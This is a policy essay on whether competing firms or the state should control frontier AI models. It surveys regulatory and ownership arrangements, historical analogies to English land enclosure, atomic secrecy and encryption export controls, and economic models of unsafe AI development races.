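# Should competing firms or the state control advanced AI? The debate and the enclosure argument

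## The choices between open markets and state control

The dispute over who should control advanced AI concerns a small number of very capable systems, most of which private companies build and sell. Some people want those companies to compete and their products to spread through ordinary markets. Others see the systems as dangerous, as military assets or as a public resource, and want the state to take over some or all of the decisions. Many arrangements lie between these positions, and people arguing about "nationalising" AI may have different ones in mind. The question became practical in the United States in 2026, when the Department of War clashed with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models and the government began to intervene in who could use particular new models.

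### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse documents and do much else, whereas older AI systems did one narrow job. The definition is loose, and the models that meet it change with each new release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Governments need a more precise definition. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs officials to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Developers therefore have to ask the government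 whether their models count.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without asking permission.

Most leading companies therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model as a service. Users type into an app, or a customer's software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the company still keeps the weights. Under all these arrangements, the company can filter requests, watch for misuse, fix a flaw for every user at once, and cut off one user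 or all of them, either by choice or because a government orders it to.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Such models are often not "open source" in the usual sense, since developers tend to keep the training code and data private and may attach restrictive licences. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, keep sensitive data there, and adapt the model to a minority language or a legal practice without the developer's help. A malicious user can also strip out the safeguards without the developer being able to see it. Release is irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Theft of a closed model's weights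 would have similar effects, without the preparation a developer might make before a deliberate release. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

How much the distinction matters depends on how far the downloadable models trail the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap looks wider on hacking and related skills. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months. Both figures may understate the companies' lead, because a laboratory can hold a stronger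 model for some time before selling access to it. Even so, a government or company that restricts a closed model is likely to keep that level of capability from the public for months rather than years, so long as other developers keep releasing weights.

### Four questions inside "control"

Control of AI can refer to who builds the models, who may use them, who decides on release, or who owns the companies. Each of these can change separately. When the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, it changed who could use the model, but Anthropic remained its builder and owner. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly divides control into custody, release authority, access controls and final decision rights, and treats seizing a company as only the far end of a continuum.

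Private companies build the leading American models, but a state that wants to build its own need not take theirs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator who appears below.)

Release is the decision whether to put a model out and in what form, while use concerns which customers get it and for what purposes. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public but gave it to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software, so some people could use a model that the company had not released in the ordinary sense. With open weights, the decision to release a model also settles who may use it, because nobody controls access once the weights can be downloaded.

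The control a government gains by owning shares in a company depends on the terms of the stake. The Trump administration has used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the case as a warning of what officials could do with shares in an AI company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes a more limited stake, held by a separate public fund with capped or suspended voting rights and no power to direct what a model may say. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which his office describes in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would place half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund, and a seven-member commission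 would use the voting shares to block decisions it judged harmful. Both plans would give the public money, but Kalash's would give it almost no say in how the companies are run.

Thierer applies "soft" nationalisation to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, while the Cairo Review uses it for growing government control over companies that stay in private hands. From here on, the term has the Cairo Review's meaning, and "nationalisation" alone means government ownership of a company or its assets.

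### The range of arrangements

The table lists eight arrangements, roughly in order of how far the state intervenes in a company's affairs. Some of the examples are in force and others are proposals. The last comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

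| Arrangement | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law and liability | Holds AI companies to the rules that bind other producers | The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers AI software and imposes no-fault liability, as Kalash notes |
| Disclosure | Requires companies to report what they are doing | President Biden's 2023 order made developers share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, as the Cairo Review recounts |
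| Voluntary testing | Examines models that companies choose to submit | The June 2026 order offers a route for up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners, by Taft's account |
| Licensing | Forbids training or release without permission | Outside AI, a US drug maker needs federal approval before it can sell a new medicine |
| Compelled supply | Orders a company to serve the government, or to serve it first | The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business |
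| Part ownership | Holds some of the shares, with or without votes | The US government has a stake in the chip maker Intel |
| Full ownership | Owns and runs the company | Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors abandoned them |
| Single government project | Brings frontier development under one state programme | In Barnett and Scher's "US National Project", Washington races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide |

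The table's order is approximate. A passive 5 per cent stake, the size OpenAI has reportedly discussed with the US government, is lower in the table than a licence but would interfere far less with a company's decisions. One law can also support several arrangements. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to obtain information, and the government could also use it to compel supply.

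The line between voluntary and compulsory cooperation is less clear in practice than on paper. The June 2026 order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Yet the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their advanced models and continuing consultation around major launches. Outsiders have had little means of checking. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not released the testing framework it finalised in August.

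China shows how much a state can do with the options in the upper half of the table. Beijing requires firms to file and register models, steers computing power and government purchases towards its priorities, and issues administrative guidance, while the leading laboratories stay commercial. The Cairo Review argues that these tools leave Beijing with less need to seize a company than many in Washington assume, and that a takeover could drive away the engineers the laboratories depend on.

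The table leaves out an internationally coordinated halt because that option concerns whether to build such systems at all. Barnett and Scher prefer a halt to both a national project and a "light-touch" world much like the present one. They think either of these would carry a high risk that people lose control of the AI. They rate the national project as less prone to misuse, since fewer people would have dangerous capabilities, but more likely to lead to war or a lasting authoritarian regime.

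### Two meanings of "state capture"

The phrase "state capture" has two opposite meanings. In political science, it means that private interests gain such influence over laws and officials that the government works for them. In arguments about AI, it can also mean that a government takes effective control of private companies or their technology. The second meaning matters most here and is called "capture by the state" to avoid confusion.

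Regulatory capture is related to the political scientists' idea but narrower. It happens when rules end up serving the companies they regulate, and it doesn't require bribery. The economist Alfred Kahn, quoted in Thierer's R Street Institute essay, observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to keep the existing companies healthy, and slowly comes to equate the public interest with theirs. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air routes and fares, and concluded that abolishing the agency was the only effective remedy.

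Governments and AI companies can influence each other. A licence gives officials power over a company, but may also protect that company from newcomers who cannot get one. Owning part of an AI company likewise gives a government influence over it, but Kalash warns that the government may then grow reluctant to investigate it. This is one reason critics of AI restrictions speak of enclosure, which means turning a resource that many could use into one that a few control. The term applies whether those few are companies, the state or both.

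### The four main positions

Free diffusion is the view that AI capabilities should reach as many people as possible, with few limits on who may use them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, takes this view in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Much of what he promises is access to Meta's own services, including free versions for billions of people, rather than to model weights. He also wants AI companies to share unfinished models with the government for review.

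On the second view, regulated competition, private companies should build the models and compete to sell them under rules that the state enforces on all of them. In *Who Should Own AI?*, the columnist Vikram Khanna (2026) argues that the state should be "a referee rather than the main player" and should provide sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing new tools. This view differs from free diffusion in degree, since even Thierer, who opposes every kind of government stake, accepts regulations that apply generally.

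Supporters of state security control hold that the government should make the final decision on the use and release of any model that matters to national security, whoever owns it. The US Department of War comes closest to holding this view today. According to the Cairo Review, it pushed back when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Critics call the wider tendency securitisation, which means treating a subject as a matter of national security, so that it is decided by security agencies and through emergency powers.

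Finally, advocates of public ownership hold that citizens should own all or part of the leading companies, so that they share the gains and have a say in what the companies do. Senator Sanders is the most prominent current advocate in the United States. He argues that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and that the wealth produced by a public resource should go to the public.

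## Enclosure before AI: common land, atomic secrets and encryption

Critics who call AI restrictions "enclosure" take the word from English farming, where acts of Parliament turned shared fields and pastures into private farms. Advocates of a government AI project look to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Opponents of limits on open-weight models often cite the American attempt in the 1990s to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. All three histories are more complicated than the versions told in the AI debate.

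### How Parliament enclosed a parish

Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. This land had owners, but people shared rights to use it for particular purposes, chiefly grazing. Farmers cultivated private strips scattered across large open fields, and after the harvest everyone with common rights could graze animals on the stubble. They could also graze the meadows after haymaking and the permanent rough pasture known as the waste. Common rights came with land in the open fields or with certain cottages.

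Enclosure abolished these rights and regrouped the land into compact private holdings. Landowners had long done this by agreement, but enclosing a whole parish that way required all of them to consent. An act of Parliament could override objectors, and from the 1750s such acts became the normal method. UK Parliament's *Key dates* counts 5,265 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, of which 3,828 date from 1750 to 1819. The acts covered some 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England, according to UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land*.

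*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how landowners obtained an enclosure act. Those who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed the petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament a list of every landowner in the parish, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral. Parliament generally expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value to consent, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones. A committee of MPs, mostly from the surrounding area, heard objections and checked the bill against a long list of legal requirements. About one bill in five failed.

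If the bill passed, commissioners (usually three) went to the parish with a surveyor, heard claims and divided up the land. At Kingston Deverill this took just over three years, from the first meeting in June 1782 to the final award in August 1785. The landowners shared the costs, which averaged at least £12 an acre, in proportion to their holdings. A farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Owners who could not borrow the money might have to sell.

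The state could enforce the new boundaries because land can't be moved. A surveyor could map a field, a hedge could close it off and a court could settle who owned it.

### Who lost their rights

Karl Marx called parliamentary enclosure robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson called it "class robbery", though it followed rules that property owners had made. Heldring and colleagues note that historians now find little corruption in the process. But the rules still favoured some people over others, because commissioners compensated those who could prove a right with a new plot of land, and some rights were much easier to prove than others.

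Many of the poorest villagers had no legal right to use common land even before enclosure. At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, labourers made up 64 per cent of adult men but only 13 to 18 per cent of the tenants of cottages with common rights. Farmers held 69 per cent of those tenancies, and some had as many as five. From this and similar villages, Shaw-Taylor concludes that about 85 per cent of agricultural labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century.

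Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, disputes the view that common rights mattered little to working people. Women and children made most use of these rights, and Humphries used market prices to value what they gathered and grazed. Losing the rights made whole families more dependent on wages. Tan's *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* calculates how much land a cottager would have needed to go on keeping a cow, and finds that even some commoners who received land as compensation were left worse off.

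The two sides are partly measuring different things. Shaw-Taylor's figures cover formal rights in a small number of villages in the south-east Midlands, so they could miss customary uses that nobody had written down. They are still a serious problem for any account in which the whole village owned the commons until the rich took them. In many places, only some people had rights to the commons before enclosure, and enclosure reduced their number.

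### Crop yields and inequality

Enclosure usually raised rents. Economic historians disagree about whether rents rose because the land produced more or because landowners took a larger share of the same output.

Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, used data on 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young collected on tours of England between 1768 and 1770. Allen estimated each farm's surplus, meaning revenue minus all costs except land, and compared it with the rent and taxes the farmer paid. After paying them, farmers kept £1.22 an acre on open-field farms but only £0.24 on enclosed farms. Landlords of open-field farms could therefore raise rents substantially without any improvement in farming.

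The open farms had better land than the enclosed ones and more grazing on commons, which the acreage figures left out. They looked more efficient before Allen adjusted for these two advantages, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Allen concluded that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners. The sample was limited because only 27 of the farms were fully open, and none stood on the heaviest clay soils, where enclosure might have helped by making drainage easier.

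Heldring and colleagues used a much larger sample of about 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of them enclosed by act, with wheat yields from surveys made for a tax reform in 1836. Simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading, because parishes that had already enclosed much of their land by agreement had little to gain from an act, and many never applied for one. They therefore looked for something that affected a parish's chances in Parliament but had nothing to do with its farming. For each parish, they calculated how often petitions from the 350 nearest parishes had succeeded. Much the same local MPs would have judged all these petitions, and some groups of MPs were stricter than others.

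Estimated this way, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent and the Gini coefficient for land values by 0.22, against an average of 0.74. (The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything.) But the 45 per cent applies only to parishes whose decision depended on their chances in Parliament. The estimate for all parishes is 75 to 78 per cent lower, which implies an average gain of around 10 per cent.

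The yield result also depends on fairly close neighbours. It holds when the researchers drop up to about 100 of the nearest parishes from the calculation, but the estimated effect falls to zero when they drop more. Distant parishes may have faced different MPs, which would explain the drop without undermining the result. But the drop could also occur if neighbouring parishes simply had similar soil and markets. The historian William Summerhill raises doubts of this kind in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer (HRV)*. He accepts Allen's finding that there was little or no effect on yields in the Midlands but denies that it holds for England as a whole.

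A separate test avoids the problem of neighbours by following rents on charity-owned plots. Rents rose after enclosure by about 25 per cent of their average level. But rents would also rise under Allen's account, so this test can't settle whether output grew.

The effect on output therefore remains uncertain and probably varied by region. The evidence that enclosure favoured large landowners is stronger, because Allen finds this effect in incomes and Heldring and colleagues find it in the distribution of land. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Heldring and colleagues also cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others.

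### Hardin, Ostrom and the management of shared resources

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument for ending common use in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), where he wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He imagined a pasture where anyone may graze any number of animals. Suppose 20 herdsmen share the pasture equally, and an extra cow earns its owner £10 but does £20 of damage to the grass. The owner bears only £1 of the damage, so he gains £9 by adding the cow, although the group as a whole loses £10. Every herdsman faces the same choice, so they keep adding cows and together destroy the pasture.

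English commons seldom worked like this. Manor courts, local courts that also made village by-laws, limited how many animals each person could graze. A cottage with common rights typically allowed two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep. Allen's data suggest that such limits worked. If overgrazing had ruined the commons, the right to graze there would have been worth nothing. Yet farmers would pay about six shillings more in rent for an acre that came with the right to graze one sheep on the common, close to the 5.8 shillings that such a sheep earned in a year.

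Hardin later narrowed the claim. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he says that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin, which leaves open who should manage it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can often manage it themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had run, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Many English manors had the same rule. Successful systems tended to have clear membership, rules that users could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. They also needed governments that let users organise without interference. Ostrom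 described failures too, and the cases were fairly small, involving at most about 15,000 people.

Heldring and colleagues argue that English villages did not make the best use of their land, even if they avoided ruining it. Neighbours with different interests had to agree before they could plant turnips or adopt better crop rotations. Enclosed parishes did more of both and had better roads. Allen's later work, *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, is more favourable to the old system and credits small open-field farmers with a considerable share of the growth in productivity since the Middle Ages.

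### Boyle's second enclosure movement

The comparison with land was put to new use as patents and copyright expanded in the late twentieth century. James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, developed it in *Fencing off ideas* (2002) and *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003). Boyle argued that governments were turning a "commons of the mind" into private property by extending exclusive rights to gene sequences, business methods and collections of facts. One of his examples is a Mr Moore, whose doctors patented a valuable cell line derived from his spleen. The Supreme Court of California decided that Moore had no property right in the cells, partly because such rights might obstruct research, yet it spoke approvingly of the doctors' patent.

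Boyle's main point is that the case for fencing off knowledge is weaker than the case for fencing off land, because knowledge is what economists call non-rival. If one person grazes cows on a field, another cannot grow wheat there, but any number of people can use the same gene sequence or digital text without leaving less for anyone else. Hardin's problem of overuse therefore hardly arises with knowledge.

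Someone still has to produce knowledge, and if anyone can copy a book or a drug formula for free, its creator may not earn enough to make the work worthwhile. Some people conclude that intellectual property rights must get stronger as copying gets cheaper. Boyle replies that the internet also made it cheaper to produce and sell works, enlarged the market for them and helped owners find illegal copies. A large market with some piracy may bring in more money than a small one without it. Because monopolies have known drawbacks, Boyle wants those who ask for stronger rights to show that such rights are necessary.

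A model's weights are non-rival in Boyle's sense, because a thousand people can each run a copy without affecting the original. But running a model takes processors and electricity, and training one takes far more of both. Capacity that serves one customer is not available to another, so computing power is more like land than like ideas. Somebody has to decide who gets it, and whoever owns it can exclude others. People who cannot afford the machines to run a model gain little from free access to its weights.

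Two other arguments for restriction also remain. The first concerns the developer's contribution. Boyle acknowledges that companies with gene patents can claim to have discovered, or at least made usable, what they want to own, which the people who fenced off village pastures could not so easily say. AI developers have a stronger version of this claim, since the weights did not exist before they paid to train the model, though the training data came largely from other people. The second concerns harm to outsiders. A model is non-rival, so my use of it does not reduce yours, but I could still use it to attack your computer. Anyone making the enclosure argument about AI therefore has to address safety separately.

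### The atomic monopoly

A nuclear weapon requires both knowledge and material, and the knowledge proved much harder to confine. The material is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and during the Second World War the United States built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, to produce them. The general physics became public almost at once. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the bomb project that left out the details of weapon design.

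President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the whole field. The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Companies could run these plants only under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material.

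Under the 1946 act, all data about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power were automatically secret. Normally, an official has to decide that a document is secret, but this "restricted data" was secret from the moment it existed until the commission released it. People later called such information "born secret". On its face, the rule applied even to a private scientist who had never seen a government document.

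The act also cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, although the two countries had worked on the bomb together during the war. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1949, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked inside the American project. Secrecy did not stop either country, since both had capable scientists and governments willing to pay for the plants needed to make a bomb.

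By 1954 the monopoly therefore protected less than it had in 1946, and it hindered other aims. Companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. President Eisenhower had proposed international cooperation on peaceful uses to the United Nations in December 1953, and officials worried that friendly countries would turn to Britain or the Soviet Union for reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own reactors under licence from the commission, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The act also allowed more civilian patents, wider industry access to data and more cooperation with other countries. Congress kept the born-secret rule and the state monopoly on weapons.

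The new arrangement made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics complained for years that it could not do both jobs properly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the licensing work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Later events showed that secrecy alone could achieve little. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Controlling material has worked better, because enrichment plants and reactors are expensive and hard to hide, and international inspectors can account for the fuel. Politics has also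 mattered, since many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to.

The closest equivalent in AI to weapons-grade uranium is advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. The comparison is loose because companies buy these chips in large numbers for ordinary business, whereas weapons-grade uranium has never had a mass market.

### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had few rivals. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Personal computers then let millions of people do the necessary arithmetic.

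American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The government had serious reasons for this, since the NSA relied on intercepting foreign communications and the FBI feared that encryption would make wiretaps useless against criminals. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

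The Clinton administration also tried to change the encryption Americans used within the country. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies held copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and few people bought the chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption while blocking the government's access.

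Strong encryption was leaving the country anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Some details of the rules were also hard to defend. The State Department let anyone export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier (co-author of the nationalisation proposal described earlier), with its printed source code, but refused permission to export the same code on a floppy disk.

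Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995. He argued that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed, and so did a panel of the appeals court in May 1999. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion did not become binding precedent.

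The commercial argument grew stronger at the same time. Online shopping and banking needed secure connections, and foreign companies could sell products that their American competitors could not. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. The government had only recently begun to allow exports at that strength. In January 2000 it lifted most of the restrictions. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government.

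While the controls lasted, large companies with foreign customers obeyed them, and some gave everyone weak encryption because that was simpler than maintaining two versions. Zimmermann could ignore these commercial pressures, and once PGP was online no official could recall it. Open-weight models are about as hard to recall after release. A company that sells access to a closed model is closer to Netscape, with offices, customers and revenue that a government can threaten. The comparison fails on production cost, because one programmer could write PGP but few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A government therefore has only a few producers to deal with before there are any weights to copy.

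## What competition might do: unsafe races and monopoly

Economists and AI researchers have two main worries about leaving frontier models to a few competing companies. The companies may neglect safety in their hurry to beat each other, or one may win so decisively that competition ends. The obvious remedies conflict, because reducing the number of developers might slow a race but would also move the market closer to monopoly.

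### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the race argument its best-known mathematical form. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *µ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

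After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, and *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to that team, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster,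 which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/2. The gain equals the reduction at *s* = 0.5, so both teams choose that level of safety and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time without the cut, so the expected loss from the same cut falls to 0.01 × 1/5. The balance point moves to *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams raise the danger because a team suffers from its own low standards only if it wins, and in a larger field it wins less often.

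The answer changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones, with *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, because at that level the second team has nothing to gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

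The table shows the formulas' values for all three cases, with *e* set to 1. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so a weak team can win by dropping its precautions when *µ* is 1, but skill decides most races when *µ* is 10.

| What teams know about capabilities | Disaster risk, *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 10, two teams | *µ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
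| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but with private knowledge and a high *µ* the effect reverses. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. The table also shows that teams behave most safely when they know least, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues more than any other result.

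### Which assumptions matter

The risk depends heavily on enmity, *e*, which is 1 when a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. That may suit two hostile governments, but a company's shareholders would suffer in a catastrophe too, and would hardly think a competitor's success as bad. With *e* at 0.2 and *µ* at 1, five teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, and the risk disappears. If each team knows its own capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.2 only reduces the risk from 83 to 54 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and considers profit sharing as a remedy. A promise by the winner to share its profits would make losing less painful, much as a lower *e* does.

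The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, that any added safety slows a team down, and that teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Precautions that made a product more reliable, and so easier to sell, would weaken the conflict between safety and speed. Taken at face value, the model supports merging teams, and the later proposals for a single government project would leave only one team.

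*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies speed instead of precautions. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on building better models. Working faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every company. Gan measures this risk as a cumulative hazard, where 0.12 means about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. A company racing two others accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. If the three companies set one speed jointly, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Fear of losing the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083, and most of the rest arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others.

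In Gan's main example, two racing companies face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, three face 75 per cent, and four or five face 81 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until three companies raced at an assumed speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. If the starting figure is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces that speed. If each extra company brings its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, companies may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

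One company's restraint achieves little in this model. If one of the three slows to the speed best for all of them jointly, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule binding all three cuts the risk to 6 per cent, but lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race.

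Gan's model also includes a case where openness ends the race. If every company published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the joint pace. In practice, companies delay publication and withhold some results. Publishing immediately would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

### When rivals can watch each other

Real companies can respond to what their competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each learns of this only after a long delay, both may rationally keep racing until a disaster occurs. The same can happen if each doubts that the other is rational enough ever to stop.

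In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), companies can pause and restart while safety research advances at its own rate. Danger arises only when the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research. Both companies race if that danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses without a government order until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Restraint is harder when companies can't see each other's capabilities, because one can build a large lead before its rival notices.

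Knowledge of a rival's progress therefore raises the risk in the 2013 model and tends to lower it in these two, mainly because companies in the later models can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. That assumption is more realistic, since AI companies release new systems every few months and follow each other closely. This favours disclosure rules, which would let companies verify what their rivals are doing without giving the state control over any of them.

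Company leaders describe a situation much like the one in these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September Amodei called for slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that wanted protection from newcomers might say the same thing. None of the models is based on measurements of how AI companies trade safety for speed, so they can show how a race could become dangerous but not how dangerous the present one is.

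### Harm to outsiders

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies hold back because a disaster would destroy their own profits. But many possible harms would fall mainly on other people. For example, if criminals used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients could be hurt. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. It is a market failure because the people who decide whether to take the risk do not suffer all of the harm.

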